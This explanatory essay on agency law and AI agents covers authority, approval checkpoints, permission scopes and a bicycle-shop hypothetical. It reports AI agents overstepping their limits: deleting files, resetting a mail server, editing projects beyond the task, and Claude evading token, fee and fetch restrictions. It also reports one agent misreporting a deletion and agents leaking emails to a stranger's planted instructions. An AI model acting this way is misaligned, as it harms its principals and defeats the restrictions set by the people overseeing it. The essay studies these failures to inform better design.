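# Which Decisions AI Agents Should Not Make Without Their Principal's Approval

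## Principals, agents and the question of approval

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal by choosing actions and taking them through tools such as a web browser or a payment card. People and companies now let AI agents send emails, delete files, buy goods and negotiate prices for them. Some of these actions are trivial, but others commit the person the agent works for to a contract or destroy something that person wanted to keep. Somebody therefore has to settle which decisions the agent may make alone and which need approval first.

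The question of when an agent needs approval is much older than software. An estate agent cannot ring the seller about every viewing, but should not accept an offer on the house without the seller's approval. Agency law, which governs acting through other people, grew out of such cases, and the professional rules for lawyers reserve certain decisions for the client. Judges and rule-makers developed both with human beings in mind, and lawyers disagree about how much of this fits software. The vocabulary is still useful because it separates things that people usually lump together as "permission".

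### The three parties

In the United States, the usual reference on agency law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Courts often follow it, although it is not legislation. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, "manifests assent" to being represented by another person, the agent, who agrees to work on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

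According to Kleinberger's *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* (2011), assent can be informal or implied as well as formal or express, so two people can create an agency without using the word "agency". Acting on the principal's behalf means more than being useful to the principal. A wholesaler who buys bicycle parts and resells them to a shop is trading for itself, whereas a buyer whom the shop sends to the wholesaler is acting for the shop. Control is a right to give instructions and to end the arrangement, whether or not the principal uses it from day to day. Under the Restatement's rules, a principal can withdraw an agent's authority even after promising not to, with a few exceptions, and the withdrawal takes effect when the agent has notice of it.

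The relationship is also fiduciary, meaning the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the work. The agent must also stay within the authority the principal gave and obey the principal's lawful instructions, and both duties are important to the question of approval.

A legal agent is a person or organisation that has agreed to act for a principal and owes it these duties. The word "legal" distinguishes human representatives and firms from software. DeMott and Tan (2025) point out in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* that the legal definition does not cover everything called an "agent" in business or in universities. It is disputed whether a computer program could ever meet a definition that refers to two consenting persons.

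Most agencies exist so that the principal can deal with a third party, such as a seller, a bank, a landlord or the other side in a lawsuit. This creates three separate relations. Suppose a factory's purchasing manager orders steel from a mill. The relation between the factory and the manager consists of instructions, pay and the duties just described. The manager and the mill negotiate, and the manager may make promises about what the factory wants, but the two ordinarily have no contract with each other, provided that the manager has authority and the mill knows whom the manager represents. The contract is between the factory and the mill, even though their executives may never have spoken to each other.

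DeMott and Tan call the consequences between principal and legal agent inward-looking and those that reach third parties outward-looking. The difficulty for the law is that the mill, a third party, does not know what the factory told its manager that morning. If every order depended on private instructions, it would be risky to deal with managers at all, but holding the factory to whatever anyone promised in its name would be worse for the factory. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, says the law both enables principals to act through agents and stops them from escaping the consequences of having done so.

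Three legal terms are central to the question of approval. Actual authority is the power to act that the principal gave the agent, in words or by reasonable implication. Apparent authority is the agent's power to bind the principal when the principal's own words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. Ratification is the principal's later acceptance of an unauthorised act, which makes the act binding as if the principal had authorised it beforehand.

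### How an AI agent acts

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. If someone asks it for a holiday itinerary, it writes one, but a person still has to make the bookings. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai see a broader set of concerns arising once a system can change the state of the world, because until then a person has to read the output and decide what to do with it.

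An AI agent can act because software connects its model to tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment service. The user states a goal, and the software gives it to the model along with a description of the tools. The model writes out an action, such as an order for a certain product at a certain price. The software passes the action to the right tool and returns the result to the model, which then proposes its next step. The cycle repeats until the model treats the task as finished. A proposed purchase is only text until the software passes it on, so the system can require human approval before that happens.

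Muse, the personal agent that Meta released in September 2026, shows how the parts fit together in a consumer product. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists its tools as a browser, a file system and a terminal for typing commands. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's agent runs on its own virtual computer in the company's cloud, next to a separate program called Sentinel, and nothing the agent does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Sentinel can let an action through, block it or send it to the user. The agent can use stored passwords without seeing them, and for purchases a payment service generates a single-use card number.

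Users of Muse also choose whether it can send email or only read it. This setting determines a permission, which is what the software is technically able to do. An authorization scope is a stated limit on permissions by type of action, amount, recipient, resource or time. An agent's permissions can easily differ from its actual authority. Someone who connects a mailbox so that an agent can find one receipt may have given it the ability to read ten years of email without wanting it to do so.

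The provider, the company that builds or runs the AI agent and offers it to users, is another participant, one with no counterpart in the factory or the steel mill. Its interests may differ from the user's. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the provider has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. The example is hypothetical, but Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reported that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale.

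### What AI agents do in late 2026

According to the same report, more than ten million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse in its first six weeks, and about a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Muse also books travel, fills in forms and haggles over bills. OpenAI followed in November with a "Wallet" that lets agents pay by card within limits the customer sets.

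The sums that AI agents spend are still small. The payment company Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026, compared with $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which Visa told 22 agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each. The agents bought or suggested something that met the shopper's needs in only 57% of the trips. Many misread preferences or did not know what to ask, and some never checked whether the television had to work with a games console. Only 23% of adults trusted AI to handle transactions for them.

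In some kinds of work, companies have delegated more to AI than shoppers have. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase in May 2026. The paper also mentions a business whose founder used AI tools to set up the sales site, produce the advertising and answer customers. When the software quoted wrong prices, the founder honoured them. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude ran a small office shop, but it turned down good offers and sold goods at a loss.

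Third parties encounter AI agents whether they want to or not. CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, reported in October 2026 that large American banks were detecting customers' personal agents inside online accounts. In many cases the customer had given the agent a username and password, against the bank's terms and before the bank could vet the software. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a common standard for dealings between consumers' agents and businesses' agents, so software may soon act for both sides of a sale.

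### Asking too much and asking too little

An AI agent that asks for approval of every decision saves its principal no work, because the principal has to read each proposal, recall what it was for and answer. For a small errand, this can take longer than doing the errand. But if the agent never asks, it can commit the principal to things they would have refused.

Better instructions help only up to a point, because nobody can foresee every choice a task will involve. Desai and Riedl give the example of a request to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora with "some beach time but also some cool experiences". The request leaves out the budget, the dates and whether the bookings must be refundable, so an agent that books the trip has to decide all of them. A wrong guess often does little damage, as when one shopping agent paid $31.43, with taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs. But some damage can't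 be repaired with a refund. Axios, in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), recalled that an agent called OpenClaw deleted files from the Mac of Summer Yue, who works at Meta, after she gave it access to her email.

Asking for approval too often can also be unsafe. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action can start to approve by reflex, and that this can undermine safety. If they are right, unnecessary questions make people review the necessary ones less carefully, and an agent that asks constantly could get little more real supervision than one that never asks.

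Meta lets Muse carry on with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised but makes it stop before sensitive ones, such as sending an email or making a purchase. A checkpoint is the point at which an AI agent must stop, and sign-off is the principal's approval of a particular decision before it takes effect. The hard part is deciding what deserves a checkpoint. The type of action is a poor guide by itself, since an agent can send an email to thank a supplier or to accept a year's deliveries. Agency law and legal ethics focus on the decision instead. A reserved decision is one that belongs to the principal unless the principal has specifically handed it over, regardless of how it is carried out.

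### The bicycle shop

In an invented case, the owner of a bicycle shop tells an AI agent to keep inner tubes in stock and not to spend over $2,000. The agent places four orders with a supplier, each for less than $600. The supplier fills them and the owner pays every time. Then the supplier, which was never told about the $2,000 limit, offers a twelve-month supply contract at $1,500 a month, and the agent accepts it. The contract costs $18,000 in total, but the shop needs only about $6,000 worth of inner tubes a year.

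It is unclear whether the agent broke its instructions, because the owner did not say whether the $2,000 limit applied to one order, one month or all spending. Each of the contract's twelve instalments is below $2,000, but the whole contract comes to nine times that amount. A $2,000 cap on each payment in the surrounding software would have let all twelve through. The instruction to keep inner tubes in stock is also ambiguous. A year's contract does keep them in stock, but the owner may have had in mind only the kind of order the agent had placed so far, and may regard a long commitment as a different sort of decision, one for the owner to make whatever the price.

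The supplier has seen the shop pay for four orders without complaint, so it could fairly conclude that the agent was allowed to buy inner tubes. It is less clear whether it could conclude that the agent was allowed to sign up for a year, at a total more than thirty times the size of any earlier order. The answer may also depend on whether the supplier knew it was dealing with software and on what the owner does next. For example, the owner might put the first monthly delivery on the shelf and pay the bill without having read the contract.

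A checkpoint might or might not have prevented this. A message on the owner's phone that read "Approve payment of $1,500 to your usual supplier?" would have been accurate, and a busy owner might well have tapped yes. To show the owner the actual decision, the message would have needed to include the twelve-month term, the $18,000 total and the shop's yearly needs. If no message came, somebody is left with $12,000 worth of inner tubes that the shop has no use for. It could be the owner, who chose the agent and wrote the loose instruction, the supplier, who never asked about a limit, or the provider, whose software accepted the offer without stopping.

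## Whether agency law can be applied to software

Some argue that agency law should govern AI agents, or at least guide the people who design them. When an AI agent orders inner tubes for a bicycle shop, it acts for the owner and changes what the owner owes a supplier. Agency law developed to deal with two problems in such arrangements: a principal's instructions never cover everything, and outsiders have to rely on a representative without having heard those instructions. AI agents seem to raise both problems.

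To apply agency law directly to software, a court would have to find that software can be an agent in the legal sense. A designer can borrow rules from agency law without that finding, as long as the problems those rules address are similar to the designer's own. Many objections to the analogy rule out applying the law directly but don't prevent designers from borrowing its rules.

### How far the resemblance goes

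AI agents can change their users' legal position. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* calls AI systems that spend money or make contracts for a customer "transactional agents". It treats as settled that these systems can form contracts for their users under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted.

The request for a trip to Bora Bora showed that instructions to software are as incomplete as instructions to people. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) notes that a human agent with vague instructions has to infer what the principal reasonably wants, and sometimes has to ask. Computer scientists call a version of this difficulty the alignment problem, in which the objective a person wrote down differs from what that person wants. Desai and Riedl give the example of a self-driving car, which could be perfectly safe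 by staying in the garage.

Computer scientists have paid less attention than lawyers to the outsiders an agent deals with. Desai and Riedl compare the two fields and find that the standard theory of software agents ignores whether a seller knows that a buyer is acting for somebody else, though agency law has detailed rules on this.

The premises therefore hold for AI agents that buy, book or negotiate. Agency law still can't be applied to them directly, because under the Restatement only a person can be a principal or an agent, and "person" covers individuals, governments and organisations that can hold rights and obligations. A comment in the Restatement describes computer programs as, at present, "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt notes that the comment cites only one article and omits earlier scholars who disagreed. One of them, Fischer, argued in 1997 that the law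 should treat a computer like a human agent when its user treats it like one. Even so, Kolt describes the Restatement's view as the apparent consensus.

One rule that Desai and Riedl describe shows why the definition matters in practice. If a legal agent conceals that it is acting for somebody else, the third party can hold the agent to the contract, because the third party had only the agent's finances to judge by. The rule also gives the agent a reason to disclose that it is acting for somebody else. An AI agent has no finances, so a claim against it would be worthless, and the threat of one would give it no reason to disclose.

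### Who would be whose agent

Cheong, Hua and colleagues also object, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, that the user cannot see or change most of what determines an AI agent's behaviour. In the standard case, one person instructs another, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the host that runs it, the developer that built the surrounding software and the user who types the request. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper, sets out five ways of assigning the legal roles. Its main example is LitAI, an invented literary agency that uses AI agents to represent first-time authors.

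| The user is | The AI agent is | The provider is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Legal agent | Outside the relationship | A personal assistant that its user thinks of as "my agent" |
| Principal | Subagent, appointed by the provider | Legal agent | LitAI, if its software counts as a member of staff |
| Principal | The provider's means of doing the work | Legal agent | LitAI, if the agency answers for everything its software does |
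| Third party | The provider's representative | Principal | An airline's booking agent that sells the user a ticket |
| Not a principal | Software working under the user's name | Not a legal agent | A coding tool that updates the user's blog |

Suppose an author tells software run by a firm called LitAI to pitch a manuscript aggressively to hundreds of publishers. The software cannot be the author's legal agent, because it cannot make an agreement with the author or hold property. It also cannot be a subagent, meaning somebody whom a legal agent appoints to help with the work. A subagent must be personally accountable to the principal and put the principal's interests above those of the firm that appointed it. LitAI's software has no assets to cover any liability, and LitAI's instructions override the author's. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that LitAI itself must be the legal agent, fully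 responsible for what its software does.

When someone asks Alaska Airlines' AI agent for a flight from San Francisco to Seattle under $300, the software legally represents the airline, and the user is the third party. The user may feel that the software is working for them, but a friendly conversation does not show whom an AI agent represents.

Human agents also work under shared control. A stockbroker follows an employer's policies and a regulator's rules as well as a client's instructions, and Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that human agency often involves organisations and intermediaries. The law handles this by treating each link between parties as a separate principal-agent relationship. These relationships are harder to identify with AI agents, but a court could still identify some of them, as the LitAI example shows.

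A greater difference is that a stockbroker knows who the client is, while a language model processes its user's request and the text of a web page or incoming email in the same way. An outsider can therefore plant instructions for it to follow. Cheong and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and others in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails, including bank account and Social Security numbers, after a stranger described the request as urgent. The agents failed their owners without serving any interest of their own, so a legal duty meant to restrain self-interest would not have helped.

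### Divided loyalty

Cheong and colleagues argue that an AI agent cannot give its user the loyalty that a legal agent owes, because its provider's rules always come before its user's wishes. They also think removing those rules would be dangerous, because software with undivided loyalty to its user would become what O'Keefe and others call an "AI henchman", willing to break the law on request.

*Agents Aren't Agents* illustrates this with a homeowner who wants a crack in the house left out of the sale documents. A human estate agent would refuse for fear of losing their licence or being sued. An AI agent without safeguards would write the false description, since it has no licence to lose and can't be sued. With safeguards it would refuse, but only because its provider had ruled out helping with fraud.

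This example proves less about loyalty than it may seem to. Legal agents owe obedience only to lawful instructions, so a provider's ban on fraud doesn't deprive a principal of anything they could have demanded from a human agent. The provider's commercial interests, however, could conflict with the principal's. LitAI might steer authors towards publishers it partners with, or give better service to authors who earn more. Cheong and colleagues report a test by Wu and others in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. If LitAI did this to its authors, it would be an ordinary breach of loyalty by a company, for which the law has remedies, including making the company hand over its profits.

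The practical obstacle is that principals can agree by contract to reduce what an agent owes them, and users of online services routinely accept terms they have not read. For some occupations, legislators have limited which duties an agent can contract out of. *Agents Aren't Agents* mentions California's Talent Agencies Act, which requires agencies to hold a licence and forbids them to split fees with employers. No such statute covers most of the work that AI agents do, such as managing email.

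### Duties without deterrence

People obey fiduciary duties partly because they lose something if they don't. Kolt examines the incentives that principals and courts use and doubts that many of them will work on software. A salesperson on commission earns more when the principal does, but an AI agent has no use for money. Developers could in theory build one that cared about its own wealth, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's point that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent. Many failures of AI agents also come from incompetence, such as misunderstanding the task, which a bonus would not fix.

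Monitoring is difficult when software acts faster than people can follow, or makes business decisions that are hard to evaluate. A second AI agent could watch the first, but it might fail in the same ways. As for enforcement, a principal can dismiss an AI agent by switching it off, unless too much depends on it or the agent resists. Fines and disgrace have no obvious effect on an AI agent.

Cheong and colleagues find similar problems when they examine the individual duties. A legal agent must tell the principal what the principal would want to know, but one AI agent told a researcher it had deleted names that were still in its working context. In another study, the computing needed for the same coding task varied by a factor of up to thirty between runs, so the agent could not have given its user a reliable cost estimate. The duty of care requires the competence of a reasonable agent in the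 same position. Licensing exams and malpractice cases have established what that means for surgeons and brokers, but no such standard exists for AI agents. Still, few people would call it competent to reset an entire mail server to delete one email, as an agent in Shapira's tests did.

Desai and Riedl agree that penalties cannot discipline software and that it is a mistake to equate AI agents with human ones. They treat agency law as a "specification of harms to avoid" and ask engineers to meet it by other means. For example, a human employee may neglect to report a purchase, but developers can make software record every one. Sellers' systems also limit what an AI agent can do. Shops take automated orders through an API, an interface that fixes which requests their systems will accept, so an agent told to buy two pints of blueberries for no more than $4 a pint can do so only if the seller's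 system accepts the order. Online marketplaces already have systems for handling payment and fraud between strangers, and Desai and Riedl expect these to restrain AI agents too.

This argument is convincing for limits that a program can check, such as a price, but less so for matters of judgement. In the bicycle shop case, the seller's system would have accepted the year-long contract because the seller wanted it. A business also cannot always withhold its cooperation, as banks have found when their customers share passwords with AI agents.

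Besides relying on interfaces, Desai and Riedl want developers to train AI agents with the duty of loyalty in mind, and they find that computer scientists' theory of agents lacks any account of conflicts of interest. The weakness of this proposal is that the provider would be training its product to resist the provider's own commercial interests. Kolt goes further and wants AI agents to serve wider social interests as well as their users', with more outside scrutiny and clearer liability. Desai and Riedl reply that a long list of interests gives developers no way to choose when those interests conflict.

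The two camps agree more than the title *Agents Aren't Agents* suggests. Cheong and colleagues conclude that, for an AI agent, a fiduciary duty becomes a "design specification" that the principal or provider must foresee and build in. Desai and Riedl recommend much the same thing, but Cheong and colleagues are clearer about what is lost. A human agent's duty of loyalty covers situations that nobody foresaw, and a court can judge the agent's conduct afterwards, whereas a specification covers what the principal or provider foresaw, plus whatever the software happens to generalise correctly.

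### Tools, providers and artificial persons

If AI agents are not legal agents, the law needs another way to hold someone responsible for their acts. The simplest is to treat the AI agent as its user's tool. In 2006, DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, compared such programs to a typewriter or a fax machine. On this view, the owner of the bicycle shop made the year's contract just as if the owner had signed it.

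Decisions outside the United States support the same conclusion. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) also cites *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case about automated trading, and interprets it as binding a company to its algorithm's trades even though nobody had foreseen them. A dissenting judge in that case thought it increasingly artificial to attribute a programmer's intention to an algorithm at the moment it acts.

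The tool theory protects third parties, who need not wonder whether the software had authority, but it is harder on users. A tool has no authority to exceed, so users could not argue that an AI agent had gone beyond its instructions. Agency law would allow that argument, which some scholars see as a reason not to apply it to AI. Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, objects that principals are not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. Users could then escape responsibility when their software behaved most unpredictably. Chopra and White suggest that the case for agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous.

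Stern and Greenwood consider whether the provider, rather than the software, could be the legal agent. A company that operates an AI agent for a customer can consent, hold money and appear in court, so the objections to treating software as a legal agent don't apply to it. They think a court might well find that the company is the customer's agent, based on how the customer set up the software and what terms both sides accepted. The company would then owe the customer fiduciary duties. Some providers already declare an agency relationship in their terms, which may win customers' trust. Others may prefer to call themselves independent contractors, or pay another firm to act as the customer's agent.

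This fits a service like Muse, which runs on Meta's computers, better than a program that a shop owner downloads and runs alone, because with the downloaded program there may be no company still involved that could act for the owner. Even with a hosted service, the provider writes the terms and can use them to limit its duties.

Ayres and Balkin (2024) avoid the question of status by describing AI programs as "risky agents without intentions". Since a program has no state of mind to examine, they would judge its behaviour by objective standards and presume that it intended the foreseeable results. The people and companies that use the technology would be responsible. Desai and Riedl object that talk of a program's presumed intentions encourages readers to see it as a person, although they accept that Ayres and Balkin do not believe this.

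A minority would go further and give AI systems legal personality, which companies already have and which allows them to hold rights and obligations. Hadfield and Koh, cited by Blycha and colleagues, say AI agents could be made accountable either by tying each one to a responsible human or by making it a legal person with assets from which it can pay damages. Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting their own registration system based on responsible humans, say that no AI system has legal personality yet. The closest examples are laws in Wyoming and the Marshall Islands that recognise organisations run partly by software, but the legal person is the organisation, not the software.

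Legal personality would give third parties someone to sue, provided that the AI agent had enough assets. It could also let the people behind the agent avoid liability by blaming it, as Air Canada tried to do, and Desai and Riedl oppose it for that reason. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that personality would not solve the problem of loyalty, since several companies would still be directing the agent.

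### What the analogy has to supply

In a lawsuit over the bicycle shop's contract, a court would have to choose between these theories to decide whose act it was. Whether the AI agent should have stopped before accepting is a separate question, which depends on what kind of decision this was and who would have to live with the result. An estate agent takes an offer to the seller because the house and the money are the seller's, and the same would be true if software were handling the sale. The principal who writes the instructions and the provider who builds the checkpoints are the people who have to act on that reason, and both can follow a rule whether or not the software has any legal status.

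The differences between software and people do affect how many decisions should be reserved. Kolt quotes a 1982 article by the law professors Easterbrook and Fischel, who wrote that fiduciary duty replaces supervision beforehand with deterrence, much as the law punishes bank robbers instead of searching everyone who walks into a bank. A seller can give an estate agent considerable discretion because an agent who abuses it may lose a licence or pay damages. An AI agent risks neither, and its provider may have limited its own liability in the terms of service. With less deterrence, principals need more supervision beforehand, so a list of reserved decisions copied from human practice is probably too short for an AI agent.

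## What an AI agent has been authorised to do

Before choosing which decisions to reserve, a principal needs to know which ones the agent may already make. In agency law this is a question of actual authority, which the Restatement defines in sections 2.01 and 2.02. An agent has actual authority for an act if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to act that way. The belief must be based on something the principal said or did.

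The agent's authority therefore doesn't depend on wishes the principal has kept private. If a shop owner dislikes a certain supplier but has never told the shop's buyer, the buyer can still have authority to order from that supplier. It doesn't depend on the agent's own opinions either. A buyer who is sure the shop should sell helmets has no authority to order any unless the owner has given some sign of wanting them.

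### Express and implied authority

Express authority is what the principal puts into words, such as "order forty inner tubes from our usual supplier". Implied authority covers what the principal leaves unsaid, including acts that are necessary or incidental to what the principal wants to achieve. The buyer may give the supplier the shop's address and agree on a delivery day, even though the owner mentioned neither.

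Implied authority can extend some way beyond the original wording. Desai and Riedl cite *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio*, a 1999 case about an agent with authority to recruit and hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant. A federal court in Texas found that this included authority to deal with the workers' housing and transport.

Detailed instructions reduce the need for implied authority but never remove it, because the agent still has to decide what to do if, for example, the supplier has run out of one size or offers a different brand at the same price. If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent has to read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the circumstances it has notice of and its duty to act for the principal's benefit. For example, an assistant who knows that the boss marks every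 message "urgent" can't treat the word as a reason to pay extra.

Desai and Riedl illustrate the test with an example. At 3 p.m. a manager tells an assistant to get a document to an office about 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The manager says it is urgent and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. Overnight delivery costs $150 with FedEx, $100 with UPS and $75 with the postal service, and the assistant chooses FedEx.

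They conclude that the assistant probably had implied authority to spend the $150, because the manager said nothing about price, the deadline was close and FedEx is a common choice. The manager may think afterwards that $75 would have been enough, but a principal who leaves a lot to an agent's discretion has to accept reasonable uses of it, including ones the principal regrets.

The assistant's guess would have been harder to defend if the manager had not been on the phone, because asking would have taken ten seconds. It would also have been harder to defend if the document had a week to arrive.

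In a variant by Riedl and Desai, the manager lets the assistant spend up to $100 and wants delivery by 10 a.m. UPS costs $95 and the postal service $75. The assistant can still reasonably choose UPS because of recent problems with the mail, so even a precise limit leaves some discretion. But an assistant who spends $150 may have to pay the $50 over the limit. A legal agent who stays within its authority can claim its expenses back from the principal.

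### What the $2,000 limit measures

The owner of the bicycle shop also set a limit, of $2,000, but it was less precise. Whether the four orders of less than $600 each and the year's contract at $1,500 a month stayed within it depends on what the limit applied to.

| The $2,000 applies to | The four earlier orders | The twelve-month contract |
|---|---|---|
| Each payment | Within the limit | Within it, at $1,500 a payment |
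| Each month's spending | Within it, unless they all fell in one month and came to over $2,000 | Within it, if the agent spends no more than $500 on anything else |
| Each order | Within the limit | Over it, at $18,000 for a single order |
| Everything the agent commits the shop to | Possibly over it, since they could total nearly $2,400 | Over it |

If the four orders came to more than $2,000 and the owner paid every bill, the owner probably didn't regard the figure as a total for all time, although the owner may never have added up the bills. People who set a limit like this ordinarily mean it to apply to each order rather than each payment. Someone who tells an employee not to spend over $2,000 on a sofa wouldn't expect the employee to buy a $10,000 sofa in instalments.

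Even if the limit applied only to payments, it restricted the agent's authority and didn't authorise every purchase below it. The agent's authority came from the instruction to keep inner tubes in stock, and the shop needs only about $500 worth a month. A contract for three times that amount is hard to describe as necessary or incidental to that instruction. If the agent had access to the shop's sales records, it had notice of how much the shop needed. It also had no reason to hurry, because a fifth small order would have kept the shelves full while the owner considered the offer.

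### What software can "reasonably believe"

The analysis above assumes that an AI agent holds beliefs, as a human buyer does, but software may not. A court that regarded the agent as its owner's tool would not ask about its authority. Owners and providers still need a standard for deciding when the agent has exceeded what its owner allowed. They could use what the model inferred, what a reasonable human assistant would have inferred, or the written configuration.

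The model's inference is the closest thing an AI agent has to a belief. Many agents display a written version of their reasoning, and logs can record what information the model had when it acted. If the log of the inner-tube deal contained "the owner would want to approve this, but the offer ends tonight", that would be good evidence that the agent had no authority.

However, the inference would be a poor test on its own. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners, that the reasoning an agent displays may not be all of the model's reasoning. The model may also infer something different on another run. A stranger can influence it by planting instructions in an email, and it would be odd if that could widen the authority an owner had given. A sincere belief isn't enough for human agents either, since the Restatement also requires the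 belief to be reasonable.

What a reasonable human assistant would do is a more stable standard. Desai and Riedl mention a hypothetical from OpenAI researchers in which an AI agent, told to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, buys a plane ticket to Japan. Nobody needs to examine the model to see that the user didn't want this. Principals can roughly predict what a reasonable assistant would do, and courts have long experience of judging it.

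Deciding what the imagined assistant knows is difficult. A human buyer passes the storeroom and sees the unopened boxes, whereas an AI agent may have read every invoice the shop received but not know what is on the shelves. The comparison is fairest when the assistant has the same information as the AI agent.

Even then, more than one act often meets the standard. Riedl and Desai suggest that someone who sends an AI agent to buy groceries implicitly authorises it to get them at the best price. If bird flu has just pushed up the price of eggs, the agent has to weigh overpaying against returning without a staple food, and sensible people would disagree about which to choose.

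The written configuration consists of the settings, limits and standing instructions that apply to the AI agent. Desai and Riedl explain that the software combines the user's request with a system prompt, a text that tells the model how to behave and which tools it can use. People can read the configuration before the agent acts, and ordinary software can enforce parts of it. But users don't normally see the system prompt, so it is weak evidence of what they wanted. The configuration also includes only what somebody thought to write down. If it doesn't mention courier prices, the omission could mean that the agent is allowed to pay any price or that it isn't allowed to choose a courier at all.

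The reasonable assistant standard is the best of the three because it can fill gaps in the instructions without leaving the answer to the provider or to chance. The other two are useful as evidence. A configuration shows what principals asked for, at least where they wrote or chose it themselves, and a log shows what information the AI agent had. But a judge would apply the standard only after the AI agent had acted, so developers restrict its permissions to block unauthorised payments.

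### How authorization scopes work

When someone connects an AI agent to an online service, the service often issues an access token, a string of characters that the agent includes with each request in place of the user's password. The token has a scope, which is the set of actions it permits, and the service checks each request against that scope before acting on it. If the scope covers reading email but not sending it, an attempt to send email will fail, whatever the agent has inferred about the user's wishes.

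The owner of the bicycle shop could set the agent's scope so that it can read the stock list but not edit it, pay only one supplier, and spend up to $600 at a time, all until the end of the month. Salerno and colleagues describe a coding agent from GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, that can save its changes to a separate branch but can't push them directly to the main version of a project.

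In computer security, the principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its current task. This limits the damage from a misunderstanding, a planted instruction or a stolen token, without anyone having to know in advance which will occur. But somebody has to predict what the task will need, and people use AI agents partly to avoid planning every step. An agent with too few permissions keeps failing or asking for more, and its user may tire of this and grant access to everything.

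Even a carefully chosen scope is coarser than an instruction, because the requests that software sends contain little about their purpose. Desai and Riedl describe the information behind one-click ordering: a product number, a delivery address, card details and proof of the user's identity. A service can check the product and the price, but not whether the buyer needs the product, because the request doesn't include that. Likewise, the first $1,500 payment for inner tubes looks the same whether or not eleven more follow.

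Another of their examples shows that a limit set for a different purpose can stop an unwanted purchase. Marla, a historian, asks an AI agent to buy any references it can find on an obscure theory but forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book that two automated pricing programs have bid up to $24 million and tries to buy it, but the card company declines the payment because it exceeds Marla's credit limit.

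Desai and Riedl present this as evidence that existing systems can cope with an agent that goes too far. A credit limit would stop the purchase of a $24 million book, but it reflects what the card company is willing to lend, which may be much more than Marla would pay for a book. The same check would probably have let the agent spend $4,000 on one.

More detailed scopes would help. A limit on total commitments, including future instalments, would have stopped the inner-tube contract if the supplier's system had disclosed the term. Some permission systems also compare a proposed action with the user's instructions. That comes closer to checking authority, but the software must interpret the instructions again, and the second interpretation can also be wrong.

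### Staying within permissions but exceeding the task

Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners had run into this problem in their own work. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 people who use AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex, then surveyed 115 others. One interviewee gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the README, the document that introduces a project.

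Neither agent necessarily broke a technical rule. In legal terms, the first interviewee had given the agent permission to access the whole workspace but express authority over only one project. Implied authority might have covered a second project if the change could not work without altering it too, for example because the two shared code. Without such a connection, the agent had access to the other projects but no authority to change them.

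The survey suggests that practitioners think about permissions in much the same way. Of the 107 people who answered those questions, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and 81.3% were more likely to grant access with clear bounds. Finer controls over permissions or resources appealed to 56.1%. Salerno and colleagues explain that AI agents currently depend on the permission systems of ordinary operating systems, which were not designed for such detailed control. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to watch them constantly.

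It isn't clear how often agents exceed their tasks in this way. The examples come from people's recollections, and the researchers dropped a survey question about unexpected behaviour because its fixed answers seemed too restrictive. People with strong feelings about permissions may also have been more willing to take part. Still, the examples show that a permission system can work as designed while an agent does things its user never asked for.

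### A false tip to the police

An AI agent may also be able to do something its principal would never have approved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal impact on the outside world.

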